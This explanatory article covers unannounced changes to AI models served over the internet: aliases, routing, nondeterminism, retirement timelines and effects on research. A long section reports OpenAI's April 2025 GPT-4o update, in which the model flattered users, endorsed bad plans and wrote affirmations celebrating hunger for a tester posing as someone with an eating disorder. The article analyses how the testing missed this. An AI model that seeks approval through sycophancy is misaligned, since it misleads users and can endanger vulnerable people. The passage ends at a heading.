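# Unannounced updates and fast version turnover in AI models served over the internet

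## What can change behind a model's name?

Most people who use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, never have a copy of it. They use a served model, which runs on a provider's servers and receives and returns text over the internet. Some people use it through a chat product, such as an app or website. Others use it without knowing, because a company has built the model into its own software through an API, an interface that lets the company's software send requests to the model. For example, a bank's help desk can run on a model that the bank neither owns nor controls.

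Users of ordinary software install updates at different times, so old and new versions remain in use together for months. A served model runs on the provider's servers. Once the provider has switched them to a new version, everyone's next message goes to that version, and no user has a copy of the old one to go back to. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it changed the version used by most of the chatbot's more than 900 million weekly users, according to heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*.

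A new model may reach some users before others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tries a candidate model on a small number of users before general release and compares their reactions with everyone else's. During such a trial, two people who see the same model name can be talking to different models.

### Fixed names and moving names

A developer who sends a request through an API has to name a model. A snapshot is a version that the provider says will not change, and its name usually includes a date. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer model at any time. For example, if a company sold a model called Heron, "heron-4-2026-03-01" would be a snapshot and "heron-latest" would be an alias. A program that requested "heron-latest" in March and again in June might get two different models, even if its code had not changed.

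A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has left the date out of its snapshot names, and its *Model IDs and versioning* warns developers not to mistake these shorter names for aliases. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the name "opus" is an alias for the latest Opus model.

Labels in chat products work like aliases, and sometimes one label covers more than one model at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's Instant setting uses GPT-6 Sol for subscribers who select GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 Luna for users on the free plan.

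### From the question to the answer

A provider can change a chat app's system prompt without retraining the model or changing its name. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions about tone, subject matter and the current date that the app puts before the user's message, and the user normally does not see it. Suppose a provider added the line "suggest a pharmacist before discussing any medicine". A user who asked "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure pills?" would then get a referral instead of the explanation the app used to give. Anthropic updates the system prompt of its Claude apps periodically, and those updates do not apply to its API. Anthropic's *System prompts* links to one version of the core prompt for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search off. Other chats use versions that the company does not publish there.

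The app also passes along settings, including, for many current models, how long to reason before answering. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company periodically adjusts the default thinking time of its reasoning models in ChatGPT, based on experiments that weigh answer quality against speed. If a provider halved the default, the model might miss a drug interaction that it caught the week before, even though its weights and name were the same. API developers can fix many settings themselves, but any setting they leave blank takes the provider's default, which can change.

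Safety filters can also change. These are often classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a request or an answer for dangerous content. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 they run on every request, and Anthropic notes that they check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. When a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in that field. API customers can instead get a refusal in the form of a normal response, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how to retry on another model. A stricter filter could turn the ibuprofen question into a refusal overnight, even though the model and its name stayed the same.

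Routing decides where the request goes, and some routers choose between models. The "auto" setting in GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, picks a model based on the complexity of the request and which models are available at that moment. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) says the list of candidates will change over time. Users can hover over an answer to see which model wrote it. In ChatGPT, Instant no longer moves Plus and Pro subscribers to a higher thinking level when a question is hard, but OpenAI still allows an automatic switch for safety. Other routers only choose between servers that are supposed to run identical copies of a model. With either kind of router, a new routing rule does not normally come with a new name.

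On the chosen server, software carries out the model's billions of multiplications and additions. Engineers can replace that software, move the model to different chips, or store its numbers with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. Quantisation makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its calculations. In 2023 OpenAI began to return a "system fingerprint" with some API answers, a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and settings. Developers could expect the fingerprint to change when the company altered its numerical configuration, perhaps a few times a year, according to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). The snapshot name stayed the same through such changes, which made a second code useful.

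These adjustments can matter more than their description suggests. Software developer Vincent Schmalbach, in *How Model Updates Break LLM Reproducibility*, cites DriftBench, a 2026 study that compared about 237,000 prompt-and-answer pairs across 105 combinations of model, chip, software and precision. In one production case, an upgrade flipped nearly 24% of the labels that marked answers as safe or unsafe. That upgrade was evidently a bad one, so the figure is not an estimate of what a typical upgrade does.

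Finally, a provider can change the weights, the billions of numbers that store a model's training. This produces a different model in the plainest sense, and the naming rule is strictest here, because a provider that put new weights under a snapshot name would break its promise to keep that snapshot fixed. Providers make no such promise for chat products. In the year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to it, each with new post-training, and kept the name GPT-4o for all of them.

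A snapshot's name fixes the model's weights, but much of the surrounding system can still change. Anthropic is unusually direct about this. It keeps the weights fixed for a given name but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which is the code that makes the final choice of each word from the model's probabilities. The company calls the resulting differences in behaviour minor but gives no figures.

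### How post-training shapes a model

Training starts with a long run in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is a poor assistant until it goes through post-training, which OpenAI describes in two stages. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

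The scores come from reward signals, which might separately measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The developer decides how much each signal counts. In an invented example, a model gives two answers to the same question. Answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while answer B, which flatters the user, scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the total and approval for the rest, A wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If correctness counts for only 40%, B wins by 0.78 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody intended it. The effect also spreads to other subjects, because the same model parameters produce every answer. OpenAI later attributed the flattery in its April 2025 GPT-4o update partly to a shift of this kind.

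### What makes an update silent

A silent update changes how a served model behaves without the provider issuing a new version name or a notice that describes the change. It is easy to check whether the name changed, but notices vary in how fully they describe a change.

A provider may announce a change in detail: "From Monday, Heron gives shorter answers to medical questions and refers users to a pharmacist more often." Somebody who relies on Heron for medical questions then knows what to test. From a vague announcement ("We've made Heron more helpful"), users learn the date of the change and little more. An update is silent, as the term is used here, if the notice leaves out the behaviour that changed. Sometimes the provider publishes no notice, and users either work out the change from the model's answers or never find out.

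Update notices tend to be only partly informative. In March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that would reduce "teaser-style phrasing", giving examples such as "You'll never believe…". Readers can check that change, but the notice does not identify which layer of the system OpenAI changed, and it lists only the intended improvement. A bank or a hospital would most want to know about side effects, and a provider can list only the ones it has found.

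An unannounced change can be deliberate or accidental. A provider may retrain Heron to refuse more requests without telling users, or an engineer may install faulty software on a tenth of the servers, so that one request in ten comes back garbled. The provider could not have announced the fault in advance because it did not know about it. Users may find the two cases hard to tell apart, but they call for different remedies. Advance notice helps with deliberate changes, while faults need monitoring, quick disclosure and a rollback to the previous version.

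### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Anyone who asks a chatbot the same question twice will probably get two different texts, and it is tempting to conclude that something has changed. Usually nothing has. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula, in which zᵢ is the score of token i:

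P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, its chance approaches 100%, and at zero the software picks the highest-scoring token without sampling. Some models don't allow a temperature of zero. The lowest that OpenAI's API accepted for GPT-5 mini in early 2026 was 1.0, according to *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026).

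Even at temperature zero, a model's answers vary because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the 4s are added first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. To save time, servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software picks an order of addition that suits the size of the batch. The same question therefore gets very slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. The difference is mostly harmless, but when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

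Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, as they reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. This software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to complete a workload that otherwise took 26, though the team had not fully optimised the code.

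Output from commercial APIs appears to vary much more than output from models run locally. Schmalbach reports a 2026 study, *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, in which models behind APIs reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 95.6% for local models. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured variation across several chips and batch sizes and found that it hardly affects tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but is significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is less certain.

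So an answer that differs from one day to the next doesn't prove that the provider changed anything. An identical answer doesn't rule out a change either, since a question with one overwhelmingly likely reply can get the same answer even after quite a large change to the model. Detecting a change requires collecting many answers on each date and comparing the two sets statistically, which is how the detection tests work.

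### Why providers keep changing their models

Some updates fix faults, such as a model mishandling dates or a filter blocking harmless chemistry homework. Because customers all use the model through the provider, the fix reaches every one of them. Other updates block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safety training. People keep finding new ones, and providers want to block them quickly. Providers also have a good reason to say little about these updates, because a precise account of what they have blocked may help the next attacker.

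Providers also have a financial reason to change models. Every answer uses expensive computing time, so a shorter default reasoning time or a cheaper numerical format saves money on each of many millions of requests. Chauvin and colleagues raise the possibility that some providers quietly serve quantised versions or switch to lighter models at peak hours, which users have little means of ruling out. Old versions also take up servers. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would retire two little-used models from ChatGPT, it said this would help it serve its newer models better.

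Competition also pushes companies to update their models. Rivals release new ones every few weeks, and a company that froze its chat product for a year would lose users to them. James Skelton of the cloud company DigitalOcean, in *The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference* (2026), accepts constant change as part of the business but objects to the secrecy. Skelton argues that hosting platforms already track which weights, software and routing rules they run and could publish that record, but don't because the freedom to change things quietly is worth money to them. DigitalOcean sells hosting itself, so it has an interest in the comparison. The argument is also weaker for faults, which a record of intended changes would not show, and it does not address the jailbreak case. But when a provider plans to change a numerical format or default setting, it is hard to see what its users would lose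 by being told.

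## What do version names promise, and how long does a version last?

OpenAI staff have told developers for years that the models behind the company's API names stay the same. In June 2023, when users suspected that its models were getting worse, OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick replied that the API models were static and did not change without notice. The blogger Simon Willison (2023) recorded the reply and noted that it did not cover ChatGPT, which probably changed much more often.

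Two years later OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model, and some developers wondered whether the cheaper o3 was a quantised copy. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, replied that the weights were the same and that a changed model would get a new API name (quoted in Willison, 2025). He made one exception, for "chatgpt-4o-latest", an alias for the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI employees repeated the promise in online discussions in 2026, but added that the company changes tools, system prompts and default thinking times in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, without changing the model's name.

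Even in the API, OpenAI sometimes repairs a model without renaming it. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. OpenAI's *Changelog* advises customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A team that tested GPT-6 Sol on 23 September and again on 26 September could have got different results under the same name. Outsiders have to test whether the weights themselves stay fixed.

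OpenAI tells developers to expect a model's behaviour to change between snapshots. It classes these changes as backwards-compatible, the software industry's term for changes that should not break existing programs. As an example, OpenAI says the same instructions could work differently after a move from the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to the August 2024 one.

### Four sets of rules

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, such as its coding models. Previews, which are early releases, may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can retire a model sooner if it finds a safety or compliance problem. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. With both companies, requests for a retired version return an error, so developers who still use it have to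 choose a replacement.

Google makes a less definite promise, telling developers that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". Names such as "gemini-flash-latest" switch to the newest model with every release, after two weeks' notice by email. When Google deprecates a model on the Gemini API, it often sends requests for the old name to a newer model and charges the newer model's price. On Google's enterprise platform, a request for a retired model typically returns an error instead, according to Google Cloud.

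Microsoft's Azure cloud sells access to models from OpenAI and others. Microsoft treats a model's weights as fixed once the model is generally available, and it normally sets the retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead. Customers with standard deployments can move to each new default version, keep their version until it retires and then move automatically, or refuse automatic upgrades. If they refuse, their application stops working on the retirement date, which is why Microsoft warns customers that "set-and-forget" is not viable. Microsoft forcibly upgrades previews or shuts them down, without offering these options.

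| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | New weights get a new name | Weights stay fixed for each name | Stable models "usually" stay the same | Weights fixed once generally available |
| Moving names | "chat-latest" follows ChatGPT | "opus" in Claude Code means the latest Opus | "latest" names move after two weeks' notice | Default version moves after at least two weeks' notice |
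| Notice for previews | Can be about two weeks | 60-day minimum covers public releases only | At least two weeks | At least 30 days |
| Notice before retirement | Six months, or three for specialised models | 60 days | Varies (29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 60 days, with the date set at launch |
| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Often go to a newer model | Fail or go to a newer model, depending on the customer's settings |

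The same snapshot can last longer with one seller than with another. Azure retired the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026 and upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1. OpenAI will keep that snapshot on its own API until 14 January 2027. Anthropic warns that its partners set their own retirement dates for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and on the Google-managed service in Google's cloud.

The notice customers get can differ from what the provider promises. OpenAI announced the end of its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 October 2026, exactly three months ahead. These look like generally available models, which should get six months, and OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule for the shorter period. Anthropic has kept to its promised 60 days, but its notice periods ranged from 62 to 189 days in 2025 and have all been between 60 and 62 days in 2026.

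Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users on 18 September 2026, but said the models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". It gave that notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash 45 days later. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. Google warned that the new model requires some requests in a different form, so a redirected program might still break. Even before the 2.5 models' official end date, some developers reported errors in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 flash suddenly return 404*. Google blamed a configuration mistake and rolled it back, but new projects still could not use the models.

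Whether an error or a redirect does less harm depends on the application. If a bank's help desk stops answering, staff will notice within minutes and can switch to another model they have tested. If a redirect puts a new model behind the help desk, it may give customers wrong advice about overdraft fees for weeks before anybody notices. For a program that suggests recipe titles, an outage is probably worse than a redirect. Azure's approach of letting the customer decide seems the most sensible, provided the customer knows the setting exists.

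### Names that came to mean another model

Google has redirected preview names even when they contained a date. Kilpatrick, who had moved from OpenAI to Google by May 2025, told developers in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) that the name of the 25 March version now pointed to the 6 May version, so they didn't need to do anything to get the improved model.

Many developers did not think the new model was an improvement. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread started by the user H_Express on Google's developer forum, one developer said that a project comparing legal texts had stopped working, and another said that the new model was failing many of their company's internal tests. One user did find it better at following instructions. People who post in such threads mostly have complaints, so the thread is weak evidence that the new model was worse overall. The redirect itself isn't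 in doubt, since Google had announced it. Developers in the thread then compared outputs on Google's enterprise platform and concluded that the March name still led to the March model there. For a while, the same dated name apparently led to different models on two Google services.

Google later also redirected the May version's name to the general release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirmed this after a user complained about worse answers and asked whether Google had replaced the version. In March 2026 Google pointed "gemini-3-pro-preview" to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 11 days after announcing in its release notes that it would shut down the older model, although its stated minimum notice for previews is two weeks.

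By October 2026 Google was redirecting stable model names too. Its documentation gives "gemini-3.5-flash" as its example of a stable model, but since 8 October requests for that name have gone to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash the same day, eight weeks after releasing it. Its release notes mentioned neither redirect beforehand, although the company may have emailed customers.

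Google publishes these redirects in its release notes, where developers can find them. But developers sometimes suspect a change that no notice mentions. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a user described sending the model 33 short audio clips at a time to classify and score, with settings unchanged since April. The results had recently become less consistent, and the user asked whether Google had swapped the model. Google's release notes list no change to it in those weeks. The cause could have been a new model, a server fault or ordinary variation, and the user had no records that could show which.

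OpenAI's name "chat-latest" makes clear that the model behind it will change, although the company confusingly calls it a snapshot. OpenAI introduced the name on 5 May 2026 and had pointed it to a newer model five times by 24 November, about once every 41 days. Each changelog entry gives the date and recommends a different model for serious use, but none describes how the answers changed.

### How quickly versions turn over

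OpenAI and Anthropic now release models often, as the table of their general-purpose text models of 2026 shows. It leaves out specialised versions for coding, voice, images and security. OpenAI's dates are API release dates. Anthropic's are inferred from its list of earliest retirement dates, which it appears to set exactly one year after launch.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February | | Opus 4.6 (5th), Sonnet 4.6 (17th) |
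| March | GPT-5.4 (5th), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17th) | |
| April | GPT-5.5 (24th) | Opus 4.7 (16th) |
| May | | Opus 4.8 (28th) |
| June | | Fable 5 (9th), Sonnet 5 (30th) |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (9th) | Opus 5 (24th) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (3rd), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22nd), GPT-6.1 Sol (29th) | Fable 5.1 (1st), Opus 5.5 (22nd), Sonnet 5.5 (28th) |
| October | GPT-6.1 Terra (26th) | Haiku 5.5 (7th) |
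| November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17th) | Fable 5.2 (9th) |

The median gap between release dates is 21 days for Anthropic and about 25 for OpenAI. A customer who follows only one model line sees fewer changes. New versions of Opus came 42 to 70 days apart, and OpenAI's version number rose about every 50 days from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2.

Anthropic may now release new versions more slowly. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Older versions may still be retired during the pause. A week before the announcement, Anthropic had scheduled Claude Opus 4.5 for retirement on 22 January 2027.

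Versions stay available for much longer than the gap between releases, but how much longer depends on the company. In the next table, the start dates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models come from their snapshot names, which can differ from the launch dates by a few days. For Gemini models, the end date is when Google starts sending requests to another model.

| Version | From | Until | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
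| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | under 5 months |
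| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks |

Newer Claude and GPT versions last roughly a year or a little more, while the models of 2024 lasted about two. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model but will redirect requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon after only nine weeks. Carbon costs the same per token but can use more tokens thinking about a hard task, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. Google has therefore advised customers to check their time limits and settings before the switch.

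A customer can avoid most of this turnover by staying on one snapshot, but then the changes arrive all at once. A company that kept Claude Opus 4.1 until its last day, then switched to Anthropic's recommended replacement, Opus 4.8, skipped three versions and had two months' notice to test the new model.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

Chat users can't pin a version, and some object strongly when a model they use is removed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because their work depended on the older model and others because they had grown attached to its warmer way of talking. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers.

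In November OpenAI told developers that it would close the alias for the chat version, "chatgpt-4o-latest", in February 2026. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes the model as a cultural phenomenon whose use in the API had become relatively low. A spokesperson stressed that the date applied only to the API, and OpenAI had not yet announced when it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It did so on 29 January 2026 and removed the model on 13 February, according to the training company AI CERTs. Enterprise customers kept limited access until 3 April.

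Individual users therefore had 15 days to prepare. Developers using the alias had three months, and those using GPT-4o's dated snapshots still have access today. The snapshots were little help to people who missed the chat version, because OpenAI had trained that version further several times, including in an April 2025 update that it withdrew for flattering users. One developer in the Gemini thread, however, called "chatgpt-4o-latest" a mess compared with the original GPT-4o, and attributed the decline to training on answers that ordinary users liked.

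OpenAI gave more warning the next time. In May 2026, it announced that o3 would leave ChatGPT in 90 days and GPT-4.5 in 30. In the API, o3 remains available until 11 December. Anthropic also removes models from its chat product before it removes them from its API. According to Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to leave the Claude app's model menu on 15 May 2026. It stayed in the API until 30 November.

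### Research on models that no longer run

Other scientists can check a published experiment only if they can repeat it. Suppose a team tested Claude Opus 4 on legal questions in early 2026 and found that it often invented court cases. Since 15 June, anyone who runs the team's code has received an error. A sceptic can still examine the saved answers, but can't ask the model new questions to find out whether the original questions were misleading. Nor can anyone run a new test on both Opus 4 and a newer model to see whether the problem has improved. Anthropic lists the loss of access for ongoing and comparative studies among the downsides of retirement.

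A redirect can do more damage than an error here. If the team had used Gemini 3.7 Flash in September, the same code would now collect answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash. A failed replication might then look like evidence against the original finding, even though the two teams had tested different models. Peer review often takes longer than the eight weeks that Gemini 3.7 Flash was available under its own name.

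Researchers are also losing some control over the models that are still available. Setting the temperature to zero removed the deliberate randomness from a model's answers, though it never made them fully repeatable. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default, and the latest version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts the setting for any model. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom temperatures either, and Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. Researchers studying these models now have to collect many answers to each question and report how much they vary.

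Anthropic has done the most to address the complaint about retirement. It has committed to keep the weights of its publicly released models for the long term, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has given no date. As Hong's title indicates, it also interviews models before retiring them. The interviews leave a record of the model but don't let anyone repeat an experiment. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, which would suit a large company better than a university laboratory. Microsoft does not extend retirement dates.

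Keeping the weights matters because a company that deletes them can never bring the model back. But outside researchers can't use stored weights until the company puts them on a server or releases them. Researchers can instead study a model with downloadable weights, which a laboratory can keep indefinitely, though the findings may not apply to the served models that most people use.

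## What went wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days users were sharing conversations in which it praised terrible ideas and agreed with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI restored an earlier version and published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, is short and apologetic. The second, from 2 May, is much longer and covers how OpenAI trained and tested the update and why it released the update despite some testers' doubts.

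Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as an AI model single-mindedly pursuing human approval, for example by giving answers that look better to raters without being better.

### Five days in April

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began moving ChatGPT users to the new version |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
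| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and, late that night, changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began the rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published its short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Published its long explanation |

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI did not say how many of them used the faulty version.

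OpenAI changed the system prompt first because it could do that quickly. New instructions can tell a model to flatter less, but they don't undo the training that made it flattering, so OpenAI also had to roll back to the earlier version. It already had that version, but it spread the switch over a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

Users could only guess what the Sunday night change contained. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) suspected that OpenAI had deleted an instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI later confirmed that it had changed the system prompt, but its long account does not include the old or the new wording.

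### What users saw

One Reddit user asked ChatGPT about a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a novelty gift. ChatGPT called the plan genius and praised the user's instinct for balancing absurdity with marketing. The user said it also recommended investing $30,000. Willison picked this as a favourite example, and it is funny partly because nobody was likely to follow the advice.

Other answers could have hurt someone. In a test that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a person pretending to have an eating disorder said they welcomed hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT's affirmations included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Someone who really had the disorder might have read that as encouragement to keep starving.

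OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It linked this behaviour to mental health risks and emotional dependence on the chatbot. It also admitted that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although many more people were asking ChatGPT for it than a year earlier.

People share the most shocking conversations, so these examples can't show how often the model behaved this badly. OpenAI didn't publish a rate, but it withdrew the whole update after one weekend, which suggests that its internal data looked bad too.

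### How several improvements added up to flattery

When OpenAI prepares an update for ChatGPT, it often tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The April update included changes intended to make better use of user feedback, more recent data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

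The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers. These votes are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to like answers that agree with them. If someone writes a furious resignation letter and asks whether to send it, "Yes, you deserve better" may well get more thumbs-up votes than "Wait until tomorrow". Reinforcement learning on many such votes teaches the model to agree with users.

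GPT-4o's training had a primary reward signal that limited flattery. OpenAI believes that the new changes, taken together, weakened its influence. This can happen even if every change passes its own test. In an invented example, an honest answer normally scores 10 points more than a flattering one, and three changes shift the balance towards flattery by 4, 3 and 4 points. With any one change, the honest answer still scores at least 6 points higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. A test could reveal the problem only if it measured flattery in the combined model.

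OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It is easy to see how the feedback signal could lead to flattery. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company did not explain how more recent data could have contributed.

OpenAI's short explanation blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, whereas the longer explanation presented the reward signal based on those votes as an addition. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected the votes for a couple of years, had apparently never used them this way before. OpenAI may have used them in some other form, and only this signal was new. The company didn't publish the signal's weight or any results from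 training without it, so outsiders can't judge how much of the flattery came from the votes.

### What the tests could and could not see

OpenAI's reviews of the update before release included offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good, including those for behaviour. But none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch specifically tracked sycophancy. A model can do well at mathematics and still praise a user's plan to make a ruinous investment. To catch this, a test has to include users with bad plans or false beliefs and check whether the model disagrees with them.

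OpenAI knew about the risk. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o for some time. The company also had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance, but it had not yet made that research part of its launch process.

The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, such as someone who wants help with an attack. Someone with an eating disorder who asks for encouragement has no malicious intent and is the one at risk. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but a model that gives a good answer to a direct question about fasting may still fail when a user asks it to celebrate hunger. The company had some tests for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but used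 them more to track general progress than to stop a launch.

OpenAI then tested the model on a small group of users in an A/B test, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The new model seemed to do well, but this was weak evidence that it didn't flatter users, because the update had trained it partly on the same kind of votes. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model will score better in both training and the test.

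Averages can also hide rare harm. If 600 users in 1,000 test conversations are slightly happier than before and the model encourages five to do something dangerous, the average still improves. Those five may give a thumbs-up because the model told them what they wanted to hear, and any damage would come after they rated the conversation. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

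Only the least formal check found a problem. Before each launch, experienced staff spend a lot of time talking to the new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style.

OpenAI had good test scores and apparently happy users, but some of its experts felt vaguely uneasy. It released the update because users had reacted well, and a week later called that the wrong decision. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the people who had talked to the model.

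That criticism is fair, although it is easier to make afterwards. A company that dropped every update that made a tester uneasy would probably drop most of them, including the ones that fix real faults. But OpenAI could have asked what the testers were noticing and designed a test for it. Users found striking examples within a weekend by typing in foolish ideas, so running a few dozen such prompts on the old and new versions would probably have exposed the difference before launch.

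### How silent was the update?

Like earlier updates, this one kept the name GPT-4o, so users could not tell from ChatGPT's model menu that the model had changed. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It mentioned the update in its release notes but later admitted that they contained too little information about what had changed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did announce the update, posting on X on 25 April that the company had updated GPT-4o and improved its intelligence and personality. Two days later he wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic and annoying, and promised fixes that day and during the week. An attentive user could have learned from these posts when GPT-4o had changed, but not that it had become more likely to endorse a bad plan, so the update still counts as a silent one.

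Altman's second post also suggests that GPT-4o had been growing more flattering before 24 April. If so, the rollback restored a model that was better than the one it replaced but may still have been too agreeable. OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced" and said it was testing further fixes.

Both of OpenAI's accounts describe an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and neither reports a change to the dated snapshots in the API, which OpenAI had promised to keep fixed. A bank that had built its help desk on the August 2024 snapshot, for example, had no reason to expect different answers. Software that used the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" may have received the flattering model, because OpenAI meant the alias to follow the version in ChatGPT, but neither account addresses this.

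### What critics made of it

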